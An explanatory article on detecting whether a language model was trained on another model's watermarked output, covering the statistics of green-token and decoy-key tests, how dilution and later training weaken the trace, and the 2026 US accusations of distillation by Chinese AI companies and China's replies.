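The owner must draw the key at random before the suspect model exists. A tester who chooses the key afterwards can collect 225,000 tokens once and recount them under one key after another. Roughly one key in 45 million would give 57,375 green tokens or more by chance, and a computer can search for it without sending the suspect another question. The accuser therefore needs a way to prove when they fixed the key. (Fernandez and colleagues' practice of trying 50 keys on unmarked text doesn't cause this problem, because it takes place before the owner marks anything and doesn't involve the suspect.)

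The number of tests matters as well. An accuser who examines 50 models for 20 customer keys each, on 10 subjects in 10 languages, runs 100,000 tests. Even if none of the models was trained on the accuser's text, a p-value threshold of 10⁻⁵ produces one false alarm on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 63%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. After 100,000 tests, the binomial result of 2 × 10⁻⁸ becomes 0.002, which is still fairly strong evidence, but the cautious figure of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ becomes greater than 1, which is no evidence. The accuser has to count unreported tests too. A tester who checks the p-value after every batch of replies and stops when it is small enough has also run several tests, so it's better to fix the number of tokens in advance.

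### Why the false-positive rate has to be known

Zhang and colleagues object to membership inference because outsiders can't know its false-positive rate. To define this rate, they imagine a developer who collects the disputed text and then flips a coin to decide whether to remove it before training. The false-positive rate is how often the method would flag a model trained without the text. Zhang and colleagues reject several methods that researchers have proposed for estimating this rate without repeating the training.

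One way to test the method is to run it on texts the model can't have seen, such as news articles published after its training data was collected. But those articles mention later events, so they may be less predictable to the model than the disputed article for that reason alone. Choosing articles from just before and just after the cutoff date reduces this difference, but that helps only owners whose text dates from around then, and the official cutoff date may be wrong.

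A false-positive rate measured on other texts may not apply to the disputed article. Suppose that, because of accidents in training, half of all models not trained on the disputed article would still assign it high probability, but none would do so for any of the comparison articles. The measured false-positive rate would be zero, while the true rate for the disputed article would be one half.

Another proposal is to compare a published text with its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a text changes what other people write. Suppose J. K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. If a developer removed every passage of the books from the training data but kept the reviews, encyclopedia entries and fan pages, the model would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne".

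When the owner draws a mark at random, the missing false-positive rate can be calculated from that draw, as in the rank test for planted strings. Zhang and colleagues treat a watermark key as a similar random string, spread through the text.

Rates measured in a laboratory are harder to apply to a real suspect. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many specialised parts. The detector flagged about 80% of the texts written by student models of two watermarked teachers, and 1.3% to 1.4% of the texts from control students, which had learned from the same teachers without the watermark. The researchers could measure the control rate because they trained the controls themselves. That rate is per text and was measured only on those students, and a rival's unrelated model might have a different one.

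### Ranking the key among decoys

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, apply the random draw directly to keys. Their detector needs only the suspect's replies, and it works as follows:

1. The teacher answers a set of questions under the real key and again under each of 999 decoy keys, which the tester draws in the same way but which the owner has never used to mark answers for customers.
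2. The tester runs each set of answers through a small unmarked model, called the probe, and calculates the average direction in which training on those answers would move the probe's parameters. The tester does the same with the suspect's answers to other questions on the same subject.
3. The tester removes the components of these directions that unmarked models also show, since they mostly reflect the subject and the format of the answers.
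4. The tester ranks all 1,000 keys by how closely their remaining directions match the suspect's.

As in the rank test for planted strings, a first place for the real key has a p-value of 1 in 1,000.

This calculation doesn't need independent tokens. A phrase that the suspect repeats fifty times can distort the score of any key, but it is no more likely to favour the real key than a decoy. The tester in the running example could recount the 225,000 tokens under 999 decoy keys. The lowest possible p-value would rise from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.001, but it would depend on fewer assumptions. The tester would have to keep text marked with the real key out of the prompts, because the suspect could copy from it, which would raise the real key's score but not the decoys'.

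For each window size, Chang and colleagues tested 1,200 student models built from 24 models and trained on watermarked reasoning traces. At a p-value threshold of 0.001, their detector identified 79% of the students when the window was one token and 45% when it was three. Sander and colleagues' closed-access test identified 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

A large p-value is therefore poor evidence that a model was not trained on another's text. Detection also depends on the choice of questions. In another experiment with a three-token window and a threshold of 0.01, the detector caught 83% of student models that had learned from mathematical traces when it used similar mathematics questions, but only 4% when it used programming questions.

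### How marked text can reach a model

Chang and colleagues write that if a suspect's texts depend on the key, this "can only arise through the distillation path", which runs from the key through the teacher's answers to the suspect. This claim is too narrow if distillation means that the developer collected the answers directly from the teacher. Hired writers may pass the answers on, or customers may post them online, just as the reviews spread Harry Potter's name.

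Training on other models' text is common and often done openly. Sander and colleagues name several research groups that used language models to write collections of instructions and answers, which other developers then used for training. The models they list include Stanford's Alpaca. A developer who downloads or buys such a collection trains on the teacher model's text without having an account with the teacher's owner.

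Users can also bring in another model's text, for example by pasting one chatbot's answer into another to get a second opinion. If the second chatbot's developer trains on its users' conversations, the first chatbot's text becomes training data. These routes will probably matter more as watermarks spread. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic watermarks the text of Claude models released since August 2026, and much of what people write with those models will end up on public web pages.

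A student model can pick up a mark without training on any text from the marked model. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) puts the mark in the scores that an evaluating model gives to a student's answers. The mark then appears in the form of the student's answers and in how it solves problems. A positive result in this case shows that the developer used the evaluator's scores, not that it copied the evaluator's answers.

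The p-value doesn't show how much marked text the developer used, either. A tester who scored 22.5 million tokens and found 25.05% green would get the same p-value as in the running example, although the excess is a tenth as large. With enough tokens, even a little accidental contamination could produce a very small p-value.

Other evidence can narrow down how the teacher's text reached the suspect model. If the recorded answers to one customer leave a clearly stronger trace than fresh text from the teacher, the suspect probably trained on those answers. Using a separate watermark key for each customer would also help identify whose answers were used. But that customer may have published or sold them. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) also shows that others can imitate a watermark.

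### Marks that pass through two students

The marked text may also come from another student. If one developer distils a teacher and a second developer trains on the resulting model's output, the second developer's model might carry the mark even though that developer never used the teacher's text. Chang and colleagues' main experiment involves such a chain, because its teacher is itself a student that DeepSeek trained on text from its larger R1 model.

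No published experiment seems to follow a keyed watermark through two students. Mitchell and colleagues' canaries did pass from one model to another through the first model's writing, so some marks can spread this way. The closest evidence on biased word choices comes from *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026), which studies an accidental mark.

A setting called the seed determines the random numbers that a program uses to choose tokens. Liu and Han found that a widely used program, vLLM, uses the same random numbers for every text in a batch if the user sets a single seed. Unrelated texts then tend to have the same words in the same positions. Liu and Han had small models write about 2,100 texts, trained a fresh copy of the same starting model on them, and repeated this for three generations.

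When every generation used the same seed, the shared phrases became more common each time. In one model, the proportion of distinct four-word sequences fell from 98% to 15%, and one phrase appeared in nearly every text. With a new seed in each generation, the proportion stayed above 95%, because the new random numbers didn't make the previous generation's phrases more likely. When Liu and Han used the same seed for three generations and then gave each text its own, 46% of the texts still opened with the dominant phrase.

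A student's developer normally has no access to the teacher's key, so nothing reinforces the watermark when the student writes. By analogy with the changing seeds, the mark should fade from one student to the next. Suppose the teacher's text is 50% green, an excess of 25 percentage points, and the first student's excess is 0.5 points, as in the running example. If the second student also keeps a fiftieth of the bias in its training text, its excess is 0.01 points, and the tester would need about 560 million tokens to get the same p-value. The fraction kept could be very different, especially with a short window or a student trained almost entirely on marked text. Still, a mark inherited through another student seems an unlikely explanation for a green share of 25.5%, unless most of the training data came that way.

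### From a p-value to a probability

Xu and colleagues tested equal numbers of marked and unmarked students, but note that real suspects may not be so evenly divided. The probability that a particular suspect is guilty depends on that division as well as on the test. Bayes' theorem combines the two by multiplying each possible explanation's probability before the test (the prior) by the chance that the explanation would produce the observed result. The larger this product is compared with the others, the more probable the explanation is after the test.

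Suppose the accuser announced in advance that a binomial p-value below 10⁻⁵ would count as a positive result. The count of 57,375 green tokens meets that standard. An observer who has seen suspicious account logs might start with the invented priors in the table. The detection rates are also invented, based on the assumption that accidental contamination usually involves less marked text and is harder to detect.

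| Explanation | Prior | Chance of a positive test | Product | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate distillation | 20% | 50% | 0.1 | 91% |
| Marked text arrived by another route | 10% | 10% | 0.01 | 9% |
| No marked text | 70% | 0.001% | 0.000007 | Less than 0.01% |

The test practically rules out coincidence, but it leaves a 9% chance that the developer did not deliberately distill the other model. A smaller p-value would hardly reduce that chance. If the false-alarm rate were 10⁻⁸ and the detection rates stayed the same, the probability of deliberate distillation would still be 91%, because nearly all the remaining doubt is about how the other model's text got into the training data.

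Another observer, who has no logs and knows that the teacher's text is all over the web, might start with a 2% probability of deliberate distillation and a 30% probability of another route. After the same positive test, this observer would assign a 25% probability to deliberate distillation.

The false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁵ also holds only if the tester made no mistakes. A software fault or an unnoticed source of copied text probably affects more than 1 in 100,000 tests. Such mistakes matter most when the prior is low. Suppose a tester screens thousands of models, of which 1 in 1,000 has trained on marked text by any route, and the test detects half of those. With a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁵, there is a 98% probability that a model that tests positive trained on marked text. If mistakes raise the rate to 1 in 1,000, the probability falls to 33%.

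A negative result changes the probability less than a positive one. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model trained on marked text, and their test detects 45% of models that did, a negative result should lower that probability to about 36%.

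## How much marked text does the method need?

The method works only if the suspect model's developer trained on enough marked text to leave a trace and the tester scores enough tokens to find it. The number of tokens to score is easy to calculate, and scoring them is usually inexpensive. The only evidence on how much marked training text is needed comes from experiments on small models. A few hundred thousand marked tokens were enough in some of them, but in others a student model trained on what were probably several million showed no detectable trace in its replies after further training.

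### How many tokens the tester has to score

Xu and colleagues' cautious formula limits the p-value to exp(−2ne²), where n is the number of scored tokens and e is the excess, the green share minus γ. Setting this limit equal to the p-value the tester wants and solving for n gives

n = ln(1/p) / (2e²)

For a p-value of one in a million, ln(1/p) is about 13.8. If the excess is half a percentage point, e is 0.005 and n is 13.8 / 0.00005, or about 276,000 tokens.

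| Excess of green tokens | p = 10⁻³ | p = 10⁻⁶ | p = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 1,400 | 2,800 | 4,100 |
| 0.5 points | 138,000 | 276,000 | 414,000 |
| 0.1 points | 3.5 million | 6.9 million | 10.4 million |

Lowering the false-positive rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the amount of text needed, but detecting an excess over chance that is five times smaller takes 25 times as much text.

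The formula has two errors that nearly cancel out. It overstates how many tokens are needed for an observed excess of half a percentage point to give a p-value of 10⁻⁶, since the exact binomial test with γ = 0.25 needs only about 170,000. It also ignores chance variation, which puts the observed excess below the true one about half the time. A tester who wants a 90% chance of reaching 10⁻⁶ with the binomial test needs about 274,000 tokens, so the formula's 276,000 is a sensible number to plan with.

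With closed access, the tester has to buy more text than they score, because filtering removes some of it. In 2024 experiments, Sander and colleagues kept 600,000 of about 1.5 million tokens after filtering, or 40%. At that rate, 276,000 scored tokens require 690,000 generated ones, or about 1,400 answers of 500 tokens. For an excess of 0.1 points, the tester needs 17 million generated tokens, or about 35,000 answers. At an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens, the first test costs about $7 and the second about $170, plus a little for the questions, and a company could easily afford either even at ten times that price.

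Chang and colleagues' test ranks the real key among decoys. They asked each suspect model 1,900 questions and received about 10 million tokens, but scored only the first 512 tokens of each answer, or about 1 million in total. At the same assumed price, the full answers cost $100 per suspect, and cutting them off at 512 tokens would reduce that to $10. Preparing the 1,000 keys took about 450 hours on a single graphics processor, but this only has to be done once. Each additional suspect takes about 1.6 hours.

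### Why more text may not help

The formula assumes that the excess stays the same however much text the tester collects. Chang and colleagues checked this by running the 2024 closed-access test on growing amounts of text from 100 students, up to about 10 million tokens each. The detection rate peaked within roughly the first half million tokens and then fell.

This probably happens because the test counts each combination of window and token only once. Common phrases are the most likely to carry the mark, and the tester uses them up early. After that, most new combinations come from rarer phrases that the student never learned, so they add noise and hardly any signal. An accuser with an excess of 0.1 points may therefore see it shrink before they reach 6.9 million tokens. The decoy test had no such peak and kept improving with more text, though it had made most of its gains by 600,000 tokens.

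### Share or absolute amount

A developer can hide a teacher's text by mixing in other text if the strength of the trace depends on the marked share of the training data, but not if it depends on the absolute amount of marked text.

The fine-tuning experiments can't show whether detection depends on the share of training data that is marked or on the amount of marked text, because the two rose together. In the 2024 experiment, the training data always totaled 14 million tokens, so 5% was only about 0.7 million tokens and 1% was about 140,000. Chang and colleagues also kept the total fixed, training students on 1,900 reasoning traces and varying the marked portion from 1% to 100%. They used a three-token window and closed access without a record. At a p-value threshold of 0.01, their test did no better than chance when 10% or less was marked, and detected more than 90% of students when at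 least 75% was. If the traces were about as long as those in the TextSeal experiment, 10% was roughly 400,000 tokens.

The same amount of marked text can also leave traces of very different strength. In Chang and colleagues' tests, raising the rank of the low-rank fine-tuning from 16 to 512, so that it added more parameters, increased detection from 16% to 100%. Lowering the teacher's temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 can weaken the trace, since more predictable text carries less of the mark. With a one-token window, this cut the 2024 test's detection rate from 43% to 7%, though the decoy test still detected every student. With a three-token window, the decoy test's rate fell from 99% to 51%.

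Repetition also helps detection. At a threshold of 0.05, the 2024 test detected 93% of the students of a Llama teacher and 18% of the students of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The Llama teacher's students repeated 92% of their two-word contexts in their own writing, while the gpt-oss students repeated 65%.

### Marked text in a much larger training set

The best evidence on dilution comes from work on benchmarks, sets of test questions developers use to compare models. A model that has trained on the questions gets a misleadingly high score. To detect such training, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues had a language model rewrite the questions with a green-list watermark that used γ = 0.5, δ = 4 and a two-token window (*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, 2025).

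They then trained models with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens, mostly from the web. They inserted the marked questions 4, 8 or 16 times during the middle half of training. The benchmarks were two sets of school science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, and 5,000 questions from MMLU. The table gives the p-values in reading mode, with open access and the exact questions.

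| Copies in the training data | ARC-Easy (112,000 tokens) | ARC-Challenge (64,000 tokens) | MMLU sample (325,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 8 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | below 10⁻¹² |
| 16 | below 10⁻¹² | below 10⁻¹² | below 10⁻¹² |

Four copies of ARC-Easy come to 448,000 tokens, or 0.0045% of the training data. That share is about a thousand times smaller than 5% but still left some evidence.

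Dilution did weaken the trace, though. In the 2024 experiment, a student was trained on nearly the same amount of marked text, 420,000 tokens in total from three passes over 140,000. The marked share was 1%, and the p-value was below 10⁻³⁰, compared with 0.001 here. The comparison is rough, because the earlier student was seven times larger and the later models went on training on unmarked text for a quarter of their run, but it suggests that both the amount and the share of marked text matter. The model learns more associations from more marked text, and unmarked text containing the same windows partly overwrites them.

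*STAMP Your Content* (2025) reports that the radioactivity test failed to detect contamination under similar conditions, with δ = 2. The training set had 2 billion tokens, and each benchmark question appeared four times. The training set was five times smaller than in the other 2025 experiment, so the weaker watermark probably explains the failure. The paper proposes an alternative test, which did detect the contamination.

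Larger models needed fewer copies. On the MMLU questions, a model with 135 million parameters needed 16 copies to produce a p-value of about 10⁻⁵, one with 360 million needed 8, and one with 1 billion needed 4. If this trend continues, a commercial model would need even fewer, but the experiment did not test models with more than 1 billion parameters.

A small set of marked text also limits how much the tester can score. ARC-Easy yielded 28,000 distinct combinations with a one-token window and 47,000 with a two-token window. The green share was 53% for both, so the wider window gave the smaller p-value, 10⁻³⁹ instead of 10⁻²⁶. This reverses the earlier advantage of short windows, because the limit here was the amount of text to score rather than the strength of the signal.

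The suspect may also split words into tokens differently from the teacher. In reading mode, Sander and colleagues recommend scoring only tokens that both vocabularies contain, which leaves fewer tokens to count. With closed access, the tester can split the suspect's replies again using the teacher's vocabulary, as Chang and colleagues do.

### What later training does to the trace

Developers usually keep training a model after distillation. In the 2024 experiments, a second round of fine-tuning weakened the trace without removing it, but that test had open access. Chang and colleagues continued training their student models in several ways and compared three tests. The table shows the share of students detected with a three-token window and a p-value threshold of 0.01. Before the extra training, the decoy test detected more than 90% of these students.

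| Further training | Change in score on school mathematics | Decoy test, closed access | 2024 test, closed access | 2024 test, open access with the training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating code and science traces | +2.4 points | 1% | 3% | 95% |
| Imitating mathematics in eight languages | +6.0 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning, school mathematics | +0.5 | 93% | 0% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning, logic puzzles | −0.2 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
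| Reinforcement learning, following instructions | −0.3 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, the developer used only 1,900 unmarked traces, as many as in the distillation itself, and detection with closed access fell to chance. The mark no longer showed in the replies, but a tester with open access and the original training text still found it in the parameters of 95% of students.

Reinforcement learning did far less damage, which helps answer a question the earlier distillation experiments left open. But the runs were small, with 10 to 20 students each. In the school mathematics run, the parameters moved only about a hundredth as far as during the further imitation. A commercial developer may run reinforcement learning for much longer, and nobody has published a test of a watermark after training on that scale.

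*Radioactive Feedback* reports that a mark passed on through an evaluator's scores also remained detectable after continued training, and that deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it further.

Developers compress finished models to make them cheaper to run, which seems harmless to the mark. Storing the student models' parameters as 8-bit numbers or deleting the smallest 10% of them left the decoy test's detection rate almost unchanged. Harsher compression weakened the mark but also ruined the models' ability to do mathematics.

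### An estimate for a real campaign

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. It attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. Those answers probably carried no watermark, since Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), published six months later, announces one for future models. But a similar campaign against a watermarked model could collect marked text from as many exchanges.

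The estimate below assumes that each exchange has 500 tokens and that the developer keeps 40% of the exchanges, close to the lowest share that survived quality filtering in Sander and colleagues' TextSeal experiment. The last column shows the largest training set in which marked text would still make up at least 5%.

| Alleged campaign | Exchanges | Tokens collected | Tokens kept | Training set in which these are 5% |
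|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 75 million | 30 million | 600 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 1.7 billion | 680 million | 14 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 6.5 billion | 2.6 billion | 52 billion |

Even the smallest campaign would supply about 40 times the 0.7 million marked tokens that gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵ in the 2024 experiment, and the largest about 3,700 times. If a developer fine-tuned a model mainly on these answers and did little afterwards, a tester would very probably find the mark. It would also help that the student models would be far larger than those in the experiment. Anthropic describes prompts in tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same narrow skill, so many phrases would recur and the tester would know what to ask about.

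Several assumptions could overturn this comparison:

- **What the exchanges contained.** Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and that distillers also use such models to generate tasks for reinforcement learning. A grade is much shorter than 500 tokens, and the student may never imitate it.
- **How much of the mark the text carried.** All three alleged campaigns targeted coding, and Anthropic says that code generally carries less of the watermark than other text does.
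- **The size of the training mix.** In a general training set of 10 trillion tokens, the smallest campaign's 30 million would make up 0.0003%, a fifteenth of the share that gave a p-value of 0.001 for ARC-Easy. The largest campaign's 2.6 billion would still make up 0.026%.
- **Rewriting.** In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), Pan and colleagues found that a student could keep much of the teacher's knowledge while the watermark became undetectable.
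- **Later training.** A developer that goes on to train the model on a comparable amount of unmarked reasoning might erase the mark from its replies, as Chang and colleagues did with 1,900 traces.

Of these problems, the size of the mix seems the least worrying for the two larger campaigns. Rewriting and later training are more serious because they could hide the mark no matter how many exchanges the developer had collected.

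### What a negative result means

Suppose a tester scores 600,000 tokens from a suspect and exactly 25% are green, the rate expected by chance. The tester can then say with 95% confidence that the excess of green tokens in this kind of text is below about 0.09 percentage points. This limits how strong the trace can be, but it doesn't show how much marked text the developer used. To estimate that, the tester would have to train comparison students on known amounts of marked text, put them through similar later training, and see how many the test misses. This would be extremely expensive for a model the size of a commercial chatbot.

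Without such a comparison, an observer can't tell how much a negative result should lower the probability of distillation. For example, an observer might think there is a 50% chance that the suspect is a distilled student, and use Chang and colleagues' test with a threshold of 0.01. If at least 75% of a distilled student's training data would have been marked, the test catches more than 90% of such students, and a negative result lowers the probability to about 9%. If 10% or less would have been marked, the test performs no better than chance and the probability stays at 50%.

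Chang and colleagues argue that their test mostly misses students that failed to learn the task, so a distiller who evaded it would lose the ability they wanted. This holds for many of their students, but not all. One 8-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 87% of the school mathematics problems after distillation, yet the test caught only 48% of its copies at the same threshold with a three-token window. The students that were later trained on other traces got better at these problems while the mark disappeared from their replies.

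A negative result is more informative when the tester has open access and a record of the served answers, since that test still caught at least 95% of the students whose replies no longer showed the mark. Even then, the result applies only to marked text, so none of these tests would catch a developer that collected its answers before the owner turned on the watermark.

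## Has any accusation so far rested on such a mark?

Apparently no accusation so far has rested on such a mark. In 2026, American AI companies, the White House and three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. The accusers who explained their evidence described who had queried the models and how, and did not claim to have found a watermark or a canary in a finished model. For most of the alleged campaigns there was probably no mark to find, because the owners of the teacher models had not yet started marking their text. The Chinese government rejects the accusations.

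### What the companies published

In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers, according to Just Security. The same month, Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026).

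In a more detailed post on 23 February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that it had traced each campaign to a company "with high confidence". It relied on network addresses, request metadata (such as when a question was sent and from what software), and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

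| Company | What linked the accounts to it | What suggested that the answers were for training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and metadata that led to specific researchers | Prompts asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, or to grade answers |
| Moonshot | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff | Attempts to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces |
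| MiniMax | Metadata and infrastructure | Timing that matched its product plans, and a switch of nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours |

The middle column is evidence of querying, and strong evidence if the metadata is as specific as Anthropic says. The last column is circumstantial evidence of training. A company that was only benchmarking its product against Claude would also send many queries before a launch and switch to a new Claude model at once, but it would hardly need the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax. It is hard to see why anyone would ask for the reasoning behind thousands of finished answers except to train a model on it. All of this evidence comes from Anthropic's side of the exchange, not from the models that the three companies later released.

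Anthropic also says it has built "behavioral fingerprinting systems", which look for suspicious patterns in the questions it receives. Unlike antidistillation fingerprinting, these systems put no mark in Anthropic's answers.

The grading requests matter for a future test because some ask for ordinary prose, which could carry a watermark. A bare grade is too short to carry much of one, but *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes distillers who ask a model to explain its complete grading method, including its criteria and how it weighs them. A student model trained to imitate a watermarked explanation could pick up the watermark.

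Outsiders cannot check any of this because Anthropic's post describes the evidence without releasing it, although Anthropic says it published the post to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the matter. The only prompt in the post is an approximation of the real ones.

### What the US government published

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent a memorandum to the heads of federal agencies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he accused mostly China-based actors of copying American models through proxy accounts and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The passage that Uren quotes refers to tens of thousands of proxy accounts. It describes methods of access but no tests of the resulting models.

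The most detailed accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI released on 8 September 2026. It says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024.

The advisory goes further than Anthropic's post by linking particular teacher models to particular students. For example, it alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o and Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. A mark could have supported these claims because they are about training. The advisory's summary and its section on attribution don't explain how the agencies established the links, and they mention no watermark or canary.

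Two articles on the advisory's technical sections and recommendations don't mention such a mark either. The warning signs listed in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* are all patterns of use, such as accounts active around the clock and new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) also lists accounts with similar registration and payment details, and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic.

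The published case is open to question. The advisory says that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. It includes GPT-5 among them, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period and months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for a later update, but the advisory doesn't say so. The models listed for Moonshot include GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download, so Moonshot would not have needed fraudulent accounts to use its text.

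The advisory also relies partly on the companies' own claims. As SecureWorld describes it, the advisory repeats that MiniMax redirected its traffic within 24 hours of a new Claude release, and refers to industry disclosures about proxy networks with tens of thousands of accounts. Both details appear in Anthropic's February post. The agencies may have their own intelligence that they can't publish, but a foreign government can't know whether they do. SecureWorld also notes that the agencies infer that the Chinese government was aware of the campaigns, without presenting direct evidence.

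None of this shows that the accusations are false. The account data may well be accurate, and the mistakes may be drafting errors. But the public has to take the link between the teacher model and the student model on trust.

### How China replied

None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Uren reports that, after the White House memorandum, the US State Department sent Beijing a formal diplomatic protest and the Chinese Embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander".

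Two Chinese ministries answered the September advisory the next day. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the reports, asked the United States to refrain from unfounded accusations, and credited China's progress in AI to self-reliance and open cooperation (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026). *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports the same rejection from outside China.

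The Commerce Ministry replied at length. Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* carries its argument, which has several parts:

- The accusation has no basis in fact or in law.
- Distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones.
- American companies' own research reports disclose that they have extensively distilled Chinese models, so the United States is applying a double standard.
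- By having security agencies publish the advisory, the US government is using state power to protect the commercial interests of a few companies.
- Some American companies abuse their market position by putting overly broad geographic restrictions in their user agreements, and the accusations serve to justify those terms.

The ministry also said it was willing to discuss AI risks with the United States on equal terms, but Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes its warning of "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acts against Chinese companies. In the state-run Global Times, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) cites experts who warn that politically motivated restrictions will divide innovation worldwide.

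If a tester found a watermark in one of the accused models, it would be hard to claim that the accusation had no basis in fact. The other arguments would be unaffected, because they concern whether distillation is wrong and who may forbid it. Microsoft's similar defence of Bing also did not depend on denying where the data had come from.

The charge of a double standard has some support. When OpenAI announced that it would withdraw its models from the programming tool Cursor, it noted that Elon Musk had admitted in court to training his company xAI's models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. This admission and the research reports that the Commerce Ministry cites are better evidence of training than anything in the advisory, because they come from the developers themselves. An accuser needs a mark only when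 the developer denies the training or says nothing about it.

### Which companies mark their text

Anthropic could not have found its watermark in the accused models, because it introduced the watermark in August 2026, after releasing all the Claude models that the advisory lists as teachers. The latest of these, Fable 5, came out in June 2026. OpenAI said in August 2024 that it had developed a text watermark but was still considering alternatives, so the text its models produced before then probably had no watermark either.

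Google is the most likely exception. It began watermarking text from its Gemini chatbot with SynthID in 2024, and its researchers described the method in *Nature* that October, after a trial on nearly 20 million responses. The advisory lists Gemini models among the teachers of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which all publish downloadable models. A tester at Google would therefore have both the key and open access to the suspect models. SynthID did carry over to a student model in the TextSeal experiment, but only under the easiest conditions. Distillers, however, mostly collect answers through the developer interface rather than the chatbot, so they would have received watermarked text only if Google also applies SynthID to that interface.

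Laws are beginning to require marks on AI-generated content, though not to prove that one model was trained on another's text. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of new systems to mark generated text in a form that machines can detect. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden labels in file metadata. They encourage watermarks but don't require them.

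Both sets of rules are meant to tell readers when a machine wrote something. A label in a file's metadata does this, but it is lost when a distiller copies the text into a training set. A watermark chosen to satisfy the law may also work poorly for testing models, for instance if its window is too wide to leave much of a trace in a student model.

A company can also plant content without a watermark. Leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reportedly contained a switch that adds fake tool definitions, descriptions of functions the model can supposedly call. The fake tools could spoil a distiller's data, and they might also serve as canaries if a student model learned to call them. But the switch doesn't show that Anthropic has ever looked for the fake tools in another company's model.

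### Altering answers without marking them

The advisory recommends that American companies "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers to make distillation less useful. According to Help Net Security, the suggested methods are shortening the reasoning shown, reaching a correct answer by a different route, varying the style, adding controlled noise, and switching the customer to a weaker model without telling them.

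These measures deliberately change the teacher's text, as a mark does. Like antidistillation sampling, though, they leave nothing to test for, because there is no secret draw to compare with a student's output.

A small change would turn some of these alterations into a mark. Suppose the provider finds 40 kinds of problem that a suspected distiller keeps asking about, each with two equally good methods of solution. It flips a coin to choose a method for each kind, records the result, and from then on shows that account only the chosen method. Later it gives the suspect model 40 new problems, one of each kind, and counts how often the model uses the chosen method. A model that never trained on those answers should match about 20 of the coin flips, even if it strongly prefers certain methods, because the flips were independent of its preferences. The chance that it matches 32 or more is about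 1 in 11,000. This design is hypothetical, and a model trained on the answers might not learn the chosen methods well enough for the test to detect them, but it would not affect honest customers and would barely affect suspected ones.

Degrading the answers can even work against a watermark, because a distiller that notices bad answers will throw them away, along with any watermark in them. The advisory says the accused companies use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect countermeasures, and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. With such quality checks, a company could probably catch shallow reasoning or a weaker model, for example by sending the same questions through two accounts and comparing the scores. A light watermark should be harder to catch this way because it leaves the answers about as good as before. The strongest fingerprints in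 Xu and colleagues' experiments cut the teacher's accuracy by 20 percentage points, so the same checks would presumably catch them too.

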